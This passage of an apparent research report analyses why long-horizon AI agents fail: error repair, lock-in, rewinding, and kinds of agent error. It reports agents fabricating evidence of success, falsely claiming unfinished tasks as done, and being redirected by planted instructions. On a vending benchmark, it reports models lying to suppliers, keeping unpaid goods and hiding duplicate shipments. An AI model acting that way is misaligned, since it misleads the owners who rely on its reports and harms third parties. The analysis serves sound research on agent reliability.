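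A mix of tasks could also explain this. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If these rates applied to equal numbers of two-to-four-hour tasks, the average would be 52 percent. With a constant hazard for each type of task, doubling the length would lower the rates to 62 and 6 percent, and the average to 34 percent. This is close to the actual figure for longer tasks in October, without any change in the hazard during a task. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and may hand over a long task only when it looks easy.

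The overall success rate is more surprising than the slope. Agents at OpenAI completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, even though METR had already estimated a 12-hour horizon for a model released in February. The two main explanations have different implications for the codebase agent.

METR warns that its benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do at work. Its tasks have clear success criteria and need little background knowledge. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also timed people who were new to each task, as a contractor or new hire would be. Someone who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so a task that takes an insider four hours could count as a much longer one on METR's scale.

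The other explanation is that OpenAI's figures understate capability because they measure how researchers use agents. A researcher may step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded alone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they gave better agents harder work, the rise from 23 to 46 percent would understate the improvement.

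Tests by Epoch AI, a research group, support the view that part of the gap is real. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch's own work to six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Researchers' changing delegation habits can't explain that result, because Epoch set the tasks. But the standard covers the quality of the finished work as well as whether the agent completed the task, so an agent could miss it without making any error that grew over time.

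## What happens after an agent's first mistake

An agent's time horizon doesn't show what happens after its first error in a task, and much of that depends on whether the agent repairs the error.

A model with three states shows how much repair matters. A run is either clean, contaminated (it contains an uncorrected error, such as a misread database schema), or failed. It starts clean, and at each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. At each step of a contaminated run, the agent repairs the error with probability r, making the run clean again, or the run fails permanently with probability b. Otherwise it stays contaminated.

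A clean stretch lasts 1/q steps on average and a contaminated one lasts 1/(r + b). The agent repairs a share r/(r + b) of its errors, so on average a run goes through (r + b)/b errors before one is fatal. Multiplying the length of a cycle by the number of cycles gives

average steps before failure = (1/q + 1/(r + b)) × (r + b)/b = (q + r + b)/(qb)

The table uses q = 0.03 and b = 0.05.

| r | Share of errors repaired | Average steps before failure | Chance of surviving 100 steps | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps |
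|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53 | 11% | almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 87 | 31% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 187 | 59% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 387 | 77% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 653 | 86% | 22% |

Small improvements in repair matter most when repair is already good. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the share of errors repaired only from 80 to 91 percent, but it doubles the length of the average run, because one error in eleven is fatal instead of one in five.

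After the first few steps, the hazard settles at roughly qb/(q + r + b), or about 0.5 percent per step when r = 0.2. For the codebase agent to survive 3,000 steps half the time with r = 0.5, it would have to err about once in 400 steps instead of once in 33. The damage would stay bounded only if no error were fatal (b = 0). In that case, a run with r = 0.2 would spend about 13 percent of its steps contaminated, however long it lasted. In practice, b is high where mistakes are hard to undo, and the recoverability μ in the imitation bounds measures that difficulty.

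The three-state model also assumes that q, r and b never change. Earlier errors make later ones worse only if contamination makes new errors more likely or repair harder. For example, if q doubled to 0.06 and r fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the hazard would nearly triple, to 1.5 percent per step.

### Do errors make further errors more likely?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a language model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running sum and report the result.

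Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model's latest addition was correct, given the sum it reported the turn before, even if that sum was wrong. A wrong sum therefore counts against turn accuracy only once if the model carries it forward correctly, so a fall in turn accuracy means the model is making new errors.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn would produce the same result, but accuracy fell as the runs went on.

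Models often get worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains, but the drop in accuracy might also come from self-conditioning on their earlier errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even with a flawless history, a drop that must come from length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and that additional drop must come from the errors.

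Increasing model size largely removed the effect of length. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the history contained more errors. The likely reason is that models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and it gets stronger as models get larger.

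Thinking removed the effect of earlier mistakes on accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh each turn, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and neither did telling models to check the previous sum first. Checking helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled up their context, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

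Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80 percent accuracy:

| Model (2025) | Additions in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without thinking | 6 or fewer |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the counts are weak evidence of current limits. The counts also measure one long answer, whereas the self-conditioning experiment measured many short ones.

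Later experiments with small models show that a planted error can persist without growing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a ledger and write down the number of records so far at every step. Without a planted error, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers, about 100 steps into a run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high 20 steps later. This corresponds to L = 1 in the recursion from the start of this report. When Serval put the correct count before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. For this error, r was 0 without outside information and close to 1 with it.

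Errors in the context can do more harm as they accumulate. *Pigeonholing* (2026) planted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in models' contexts and found that performance fell by 10 to 62 percent, depending on the model. Models became more susceptible as the number of mistaken turns grew, and they became more confident after seeing the planted answers.

A failed attempt can also be useful, though. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved more problems by starting over than by looking at their own failed program, but at 7 billion parameters the difference disappeared. A larger model may be able to use the clues a failed program contains about what to change. A wrong sum has no such clues, which may be why this result seems to conflict with the finding that size doesn't help.

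It's unclear how much self-conditioning explains the failures of real agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 percent resembled self-conditioning, mostly because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. An agent may repeat an action because its surroundings have not changed, rather than because the earlier attempt is in its context.

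### How often agents repair their own errors

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how agents repaired errors during ordinary work. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as repaired if the agent, without outside help, removed it or found a valid way around it.

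The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52 percent. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46 percent, Kimi K2.5 61 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66 percent. GPT-5 repaired 33 percent on websites, but its tasks and software were different. Repairs came after a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest took 78. Agents typically recognised an error within about a step, but the time they took to correct it varied much more.

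Repair went together with success. Among the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in the following shares:

| Errors repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| None | 20.6% |
| Some | 18.0% |

These figures are a correlation, so they don't show that partial repair is worthless. An easy task makes errors easy to fix and the rest of the work easy to finish, so repair and success would go together even if neither caused the other. Partly repaired runs are also more likely to involve long or difficult tasks, because they must contain at least two errors, while runs in the other two groups may contain only one. The figures also pool different models, and a stronger agent may both repair more errors and complete more tasks for reasons unrelated to repair.

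The same caution applies to evidence that agents learn from repairing errors. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76 percent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 percent of other errors. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked. But the comparison starts with an error that the agent managed to repair, so later errors of the same type may just be easier to repair.

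*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that repair causes success. Its monitor offers advice when an agent seems stuck or seems to be reasoning without evidence. At 200 such points, the researchers copied the run, gave advice to one copy and let the other continue without it. Both copies started from the same state, so task difficulty can't explain a difference between them.

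Advice raised the share of runs that recovered from the immediate problem from 33.5 to 60.5 percent. Across 200 pairs of runs, the final score was higher with advice in 74, the same in 101 and lower in 25. Some of the benefit could have come from the advice itself rather than the repair. A language model judged whether each run had recovered, and people agreed with it in 82 percent of the cases they checked. The agents used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so a stronger one might gain less from advice.

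### When errors enter, lock in and become visible

A repair rate is an average over the whole time an error persists, but the chance of repair may change during that time. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents doing command-line tasks, using seven models from 2025 or earlier. In 71 percent of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

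In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the researchers marked three steps: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on track (lock-in) and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for lock-in and about step 16 for the first visible sign, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

The five steps between the first two medians overstate the time available for repair. The median gap between error and lock-in within a single run was one step, and 39 percent of runs had no gap. But in 239 runs, the error stayed repairable for more than ten steps. Constant values of r and b therefore describe real agents poorly, since r falls to zero almost at once for many errors.

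In one failed run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled into the wrong directory, where it wrote every page of the site. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

What agents did after lock-in varied:

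| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median further steps | Share of all wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 2 | 4% |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 21 | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 | 29% |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 9 | 15% |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 | 13% |

Agents fabricated success at some point in 26 percent of failed runs, and 84 percent of these fabrications began at or after lock-in, when the work was already beyond repair. An owner who relied on the agent's own report would be most misled at that stage.

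These labels depend on hindsight, because Zhao and colleagues define lock-in by the absence of any later recovery. That absence doesn't prove that recovery was impossible. Lock-in was also hard to predict. A separate language model that read each run as it unfolded flagged at most 9 percent of failures before lock-in.

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) tested lock-in more directly. It took failed attempts to plan a trip, kept the first k steps unchanged and had a fixed model continue from there. If the new continuation satisfied the requirement that the original had violated, the error was not yet locked in after k steps. Repeating this for different k finds the last point from which a new continuation can still succeed.

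In the 20 cases that could be labeled, the error locked in partway through the run 14 times, at the first step 4 times, and at the end twice. A separate check found values that contradicted the agent's own search results in 27 of 112 failed runs. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value earlier and first wrote the wrong one while assembling the final plan. An error can thus lock in, or become hard to avoid, several steps before the agent writes it down.

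The lock-in point this method finds depends on the model that continues the run, since a stronger one might recover from a later step. With one continuation per step, the result fell within one step of the majority answer in only 63 percent of cases.

Multi-agent systems also tend to go wrong early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs from six such systems. In the 88 runs where they could compare the positions of the original error and the visible failure, the error came a median of 18 percent of the way through, and the failure appeared a median of 67 percent of the run later.

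In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19 an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, one checker noted that some distances were simulated and still approved the answer. Agents that tried to recover typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they returned to the same loop in another form.

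None of the recovery attempts fully removed the error, but the sample contains only failed runs, so it would exclude any run in which an agent fixed its error and finished the task. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked the whole set. Its judgments roughly matched existing human labels. In 59 percent of runs, it placed the origin within one step of the error that people had called decisive, and in many of the rest it placed the origin earlier.

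Successful runs suggest that agents need to respond to warnings as well as receive them. In the command-line study, error signals appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one before lock-in in 92 percent of the successful runs and 37 percent of the failed ones. Errors without a signal are even harder to correct. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but overlooked details without a message to prompt them. *The Horizon Gap* discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting without outside feedback. If so, better models could lower both q and r.

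### What rewinding and shorter contexts can repair

An agent that recognises an error may still be unable to undo its effects. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving the agent's context and the files it is working on as a checkpoint at each decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the context and files from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

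In one task used to test AgentRewind, a tool that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical data and build a catalogue of image files, leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue tool in the wrong mode, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. An agent that carried on made new broken files, but they did not match the originals. An agent that started over recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the library each time, and it failed in all 26 restarts. An agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue tool, kept the repairs and finished the task.

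Across 82 engineering tasks, rewinding raised the success rate of agents using GPT-5.4 from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. In paired runs started from 50 states where an agent had got stuck, agents that could rewind completed the task 30 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for agents that could only continue. This is good evidence that leftover damage helped keep them stuck. But Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks from work where many operations are hard to reverse, which suits their method. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, rewinding raised success less, from 78.7 to 83.1 percent, and starting over with notes lowered it to 70.8 percent.

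Removing one part of the system at a time showed that the parts depend on each other:

| Version | Success on the 82 tasks |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no notes | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than not rewinding at all. The agent no longer had a record of its changes to the files, but the changes were still there. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of an error from its effects and reaches the conclusion in its title. It also points out that earlier tests of self-conditioning, such as the running sum, could not reveal this harm because they had no environment where an error could persist.

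When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only the most recent turns, it kept a running sum more accurately because fewer of its errors were in view. The model didn't need the earlier turns, since each new sum depends only on the last sum and the new number. An agent working on a codebase, however, may need to know in week three why it changed a schema in week one. If developers delete that record, they remove a possible source of self-conditioning, but they also lose the explanation for code that is still running.

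A more selective approach shows an agent information about errors only when it applies. When Ji and colleagues removed advice about past failures from a list that an agent kept in context throughout a simulated shopping task, the agent's average score rose from 0.335 to 0.391. Their monitor stores such advice elsewhere and supplies it when a matching problem occurs.

Rewinding also requires the agent to know that something is wrong. In the engineering tasks, an automatic checker described the first unmet requirement after every submission. Without such a checker, the agent has to judge its own work. *PIVOT* repairs a plan from the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, and on shopping tasks most of the difficulty was in finding the error. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 50.8 percent of cases on its own, 55.8 percent when it used the method and judged its own plans, and 98.3 percent when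 the benchmark told it which requirements it had missed.

The agent then has to choose a checkpoint from before the original error, but not so early that it discards good work. This gets harder as runs get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked language models to find the first error in other agents' runs, and their accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs.

Restoring the agent's own state can also lead it to repeat a mistake that came from its plan or instructions. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring state alone would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures they studied. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Notes from the failed attempt may help the agent correct a bad plan, but not if they repeat the false belief behind it.

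Zhuang and colleagues' method can restore only the files in the agent's workspace. Suppose the codebase agent has emailed customers invoices with the wrong amounts. Rewinding can restore the billing code and remove the emails from the agent's context, but the customers still have them. Unless the agent's notes mention the emails, the agent may send a second set without explaining the first. Actions that can't be undone, like sending these emails, have to be checked before the agent takes them.

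## Which kind of error limits long autonomous work today

Better planning, better records and clearer instructions each prevent different errors, so a developer with limited time has to choose which to work on first. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from offline reinforcement learning and predates current agents. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans, Levine and Kumar (2024) asked why agents that learned from recorded data often did worse than plain imitation, a problem most researchers blamed on inaccurate value estimates.

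These agents first estimate the value of actions from the recordings, then train a policy to prefer highly valued actions. Park and colleagues combined three methods of learning values with three methods of training the policy, and varied the amount of data for each stage separately. The choice of policy method often affected the results more than the choice of value method. One common policy method copies the recorded actions, giving extra weight to the highly valued ones. Performance was often much better with a method that shifts the policy's own actions towards higher estimated values while keeping them close to the recorded ones.

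They also measured how far each policy's actions were from near-optimal ones. Policies tended to be much less accurate in situations they reached on their own than in situations like those in the recordings. So the evidence in 2024 pointed more to policy error and covariate shift than to value errors.

The lead author's 2025 work on long tasks led to a different conclusion. Longer value targets helped a lot in the humanoid maze but not on the eight-cube task, so the main obstacle can change with the task and its length.

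### What the four errors look like in a language-model agent

The robot agents had separate networks for values and policy, so researchers could change one and keep the other. A language-model agent usually does everything with a single network, so the four kinds of error describe its behaviour and don't correspond to separate parts of the network.

| Kind of error | In a language-model agent | In the codebase |
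|---|---|---|
| Policy | A slip in execution | It knows which branch to edit and edits another |
| Value estimate | A misjudgement of whether work is good or finished | It declares a migration finished when it will fail under normal traffic |
| Objective | A wrong idea of the request | It rewrites a module that the owner wanted documented |
| World model | A wrong picture of the files, tools or task state | It believes that a backup exists |

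The mapping is loose in places. Strictly, a world model predicts what will happen next, while the last row concerns what is true now. But an agent often believes a backup exists because it predicted that its backup command would work and never checked. Similarly, an agent that says "this is finished" is predicting that the owner will accept the work.

The same behaviour can also fit several rows. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that deletes a database backup before it has finished transferring the data, and classifies this as a planning error, which is closest to a policy error. If the agent thought the transfer was complete, though, it was wrong about the task state. If it knew the transfer was still running and thought the backup was no longer worth keeping, it made a value error.

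### What failure labels show about execution

That study is the broadest attempt so far to find out which failures become more common on longer tasks. The researchers made longer versions of tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, and a language model sorted the failures into seven categories.

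Planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer. Planning failures, such as doing steps in the wrong order, are evidence of policy error. Memory failures are harder to classify, because forgetting a constraint in the request leaves the agent with a wrong objective, while forgetting which files it has changed leaves it with a wrong picture of the world. The result therefore doesn't identify execution as the main problem.

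It also can't rule out value errors, because none of the seven categories covers an agent misjudging the quality of its own work. If an agent stops early because it thinks a poor result is good enough, the annotator has to choose another label, such as a planning error or a false assumption.

The labels also depend on the annotator. On a pilot set of 40 runs, human annotators had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The categories can overlap, so two careful readers might label the same run differently and both be right. The automatic judge had a higher agreement score with the human labels, 0.84, but this shows only that it applies the categories much as those annotators did.

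Scores fall more with task length in some kinds of work than in others. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for those that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for those that take at least two hours. On document-processing tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. In a pilot study, the researchers noticed that human time is a poor guide to how many actions an agent needs, which may explain the difference. If a two-hour document task takes an agent few extra steps, the agent has few extra chances to make a mistake.

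### Losing track of the task state

In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that long tasks fail largely because agents lose track of what they have done and what remains. An agent ordinarily works, tracks its progress and decides when it has finished, all in one growing context. If it wrongly concludes that a step is complete, later steps rely on that conclusion.

Their system divides the work among three roles:

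1. A manager reads a record of the task state and defines the next subtask. It can't see or change the files itself.
2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context, without the history of earlier rounds.
3. An auditor inspects the result with read-only tools and reports what has actually changed.
4. The manager updates the record, and marks an item as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it.

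With the Qwen 3.7-Plus model, this raised success from 51.8 to 80.7 percent on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that require switching between graphical programs and the command line. The gain was smaller on command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.2 percent. On OSWorld 2.0, a difficult set of desktop tasks, success rose only from 2.8 to 8.3 percent, so most failures there must have other causes.

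These results show that the arrangement matters, but not which error it reduces. The record helps the agent know the state of the task, which corrects its world model. The auditor replaces the agent's judgement of its own work, which corrects its value estimate. The fresh context removes the agent's earlier mistakes from view, which prevents any self-conditioning. Ma and colleagues changed all three together. They could separate the effects by keeping the record and letting the executor decide when an item is complete, or by keeping the auditor and putting its reports in one long context.

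The same model normally played all three roles, so the auditor had no knowledge or skill that the executor lacked, yet it could still catch unfinished work when it looked at the files afresh. Some of the misjudgement in ordinary set-ups therefore seems to come from having the agent judge its own work, and developers may be able to reduce it without a better model.

More memory doesn't help by itself. Khanal and colleagues tested a simple memory of earlier events on the same ten models, and on long tasks it either made no difference or lowered the score. In the record used by Ma and colleagues, however, nothing counts as done until the auditor has checked it. A memory that also stores the agent's mistaken beliefs could make them last longer, but neither study tested this explanation.

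### Judging whether work is good

Most evidence on value errors comes from tasks that a program can't score, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR includes some of these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

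The philosophy task tests value estimates better because the model only has to judge. A poor evaluation design could come from bad judgement, but also from not knowing what METR needs or from carrying out a good idea badly. Models are also improving at design. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

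Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement on its own in *TASTE*. They had a model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, with labels only from researchers who were strongly confident. For each pair, a model picks the proposal it thinks the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

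This difference could matter a lot when an agent chooses among many options. Suppose it compares eight proposals in a three-round knockout. If the best proposal has a 0.77 chance of winning each comparison, it wins the knockout 46 percent of the time. At 0.6 it wins 22 percent of the time, and with coin flips 12.5 percent. An agent that starts a month of work on a weak proposal may waste the month even if it makes no further mistakes.

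But the estimate for each model has a margin of error of about ten points, so a score of 60 percent could be close to chance. The answers counted as correct are also researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement among researchers at only 53 percent before the discussions and the filtering for confidence.

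Some of the errors may be objective errors rather than value errors. Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it. A model that does this may be forecasting accurately but applying the wrong standard.

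In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which were then compared with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and general methods as people in each field but seldom the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled, which suggests that the models weren't simply finding good ideas that people had missed. The proposals also lagged behind the real papers most in expected chance of success and least in presentation. Models therefore seem better at choosing a promising area than at predicting which specific plan will work.

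### False reports of success

Agents also misjudge work they have just done, or at least misreport it. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks involving everyday apps and made versions with four hazards, first one at a time and then all together:

- a message in which someone other than the user asks for a change to the task
- text in a record that tells the agent to do something unrelated
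- a suggestion to change data in an app that the task doesn't involve
- an error message that doesn't show whether the agent's last action took effect

The instructions and the correct result stayed the same in every version. Across 16 models, the success rate fell from 69.5 percent without hazards to 31.3 percent with all of them. False claims, in which the agent reported an unfinished task as done or claimed an action it never took, rose from 27.4 to 61.4 percent of runs.

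The hazards made agents fail more often, but apparently did little to change how often they reported a failure as a success. Agents failed in 30.5 percent of runs without hazards and 68.7 percent with all four. If all the false claims came from failed runs, agents made them in about 90 percent of failures without hazards and 89 percent with them. (This is approximate, since an agent can also complete a task and make a false claim about it.) The increase in false claims is therefore not strong evidence that value estimates get worse in difficult conditions.

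False reports of success accompany nine in ten failures, which is a serious problem at any task length. An agent that believes it has succeeded won't look for the error, and neither will an owner who trusts the report. False reports therefore keep r low in the three-state model of repair.

But a false report doesn't show what the agent believed. An agent that sends money to the wrong person because a friend's message told it to may sincerely report success, having misunderstood whose instructions count. Another may wrongly believe that a payment went through, and a third may know that it failed and lie. Lia and Dipta also varied the hazards but not the task length, so their results don't show that false reports become more common in longer runs.

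### Misunderstanding the request

The individual hazards provide better evidence about objective errors. In one task, the user asks the agent to set a particular password. An email from someone the user knows then asks the agent to use a different one, saying the user's choice is too short. An agent that follows the email makes an objective error, because it takes its goal from someone other than the user.

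Messages like this were the most damaging hazard for the strongest group of models, which failed 55 percent of the tasks they had passed without one. The ambiguous error message did the most damage to the weakest group, which failed 34 percent of the tasks they had passed without it. An agent handles that error correctly by checking whether the action took effect before trying again, so failures there mostly involve a false belief about the world. As models get stronger, objective errors may therefore replace world-model errors as the main obstacle, at least in tasks like these. But Lia and Dipta didn't classify the hazards this way, and a model might obey the email because it assumes that the sender speaks for the user, which would be a world-model error.

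Repeated attempts help distinguish misunderstandings from slips. A random slip will often disappear on a second try, but an agent that misunderstands whose instructions count will probably do so again. On tasks without hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93 percent in a single try. With all four hazards, it passed only 44 percent, even counting the best of four tries. Most of the new failures were therefore systematic, so execution slips are an unlikely explanation.

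Experienced users report similar problems in ordinary use, where no hazards were planted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, and tends to aim for whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's judgement, based partly on other people's reactions, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

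### A year of running a vending machine

Simulated businesses test all four kinds of error over a long run. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Backlund and Petersson introduced the original version in 2025, and every model they tested had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or drifted into long loops unrelated to the business, and they seldom recovered. The collapses were not clearly connected to when the context filled up, so a lack of memory probably did not cause them. Many began with a mistake about the state of the world, such as treating goods as delivered when they were still on the way.

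Leading models now do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a newer version, starts each model with $500 and scores its bank balance at the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, with a reported spread of $1,074. If even one of those runs had ended near zero, the spread would have been at least about $3,500, so none of them can have collapsed completely. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages for three other models:

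| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

A large gap at the end of a long run doesn't show that errors compounded. GPT-6 Sol finished $5,193 ahead of Opus 5.5, and a steady difference of $14 a day would explain that. In a business, early mistakes can also cost more than late ones because they leave less money for stock. To tell the two apart, an analyst would have to check whether the gap between the balances grew at a steady or increasing rate.

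Objective errors also don't show up in the final balance. All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. A real owner would probably count this deception as failure, but on the benchmark it can only raise the score. The models may have correctly inferred that only the balance counts, in which case the mistake lies in the benchmark's objective.

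The error behind a poor result can be hard to identify. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on a vending-machine benchmark. It recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it and suspected that the suppliers were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The small orders are policy errors if the model knew that larger ones would pay better, and value errors if it underestimated the savings. They could also follow from its suspicions about the suppliers, which were partly right because the benchmark does include suppliers that cheat or go bankrupt.

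Even the measured rate of collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Khanal and colleagues count a run as a "meltdown" when the mix of tools in the agent's five most recent calls suddenly becomes much more varied. By this measure the strongest models melted down most often, in up to 19 percent of runs, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. But the measure would miss an agent that keeps repeating one useless command, and it might flag an agent that sensibly tries several tools in a row.

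Success in a simulated business may also be a poor predictor of success in a real one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up businesses and run them with real money. The businesses on display had made between zero and four sales each, and all had lost money. One that prints funeral programmes had two sales and a loss of $503. The losses could reflect a value error, because a new business needs a forecast of whether anyone will want the product, while a vending machine already has customers. But many businesses started by people also lose money at first, so without a human comparison the losses are weak evidence.

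### What automatic checks hide

Benchmarks tend to make value errors look less important than they are in ordinary work. Automatic scoring requires tasks where a program can recognise a good result. On such tasks the agent can often run similar tests itself, so it needs little judgement. If the benchmark also gives feedback during the run, that feedback replaces the agent's judgement altogether.

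In Zhang and colleagues' shopping experiment, such feedback raised Claude Opus 4.6's success from just over half of cases to nearly all. Without it, the model may have misjudged its plan, misread the request or overlooked something in its search results.

Training may have widened the gap. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm or hard to define. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that time horizons at 80 percent success are 33 times longer when estimated from benchmarks than in OpenAI's internal data. Poor judgement could explain some of that difference, but so could messier tasks, missing background knowledge and impatient users. The benchmark figure is also an extrapolation.

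### An experiment that would decide it

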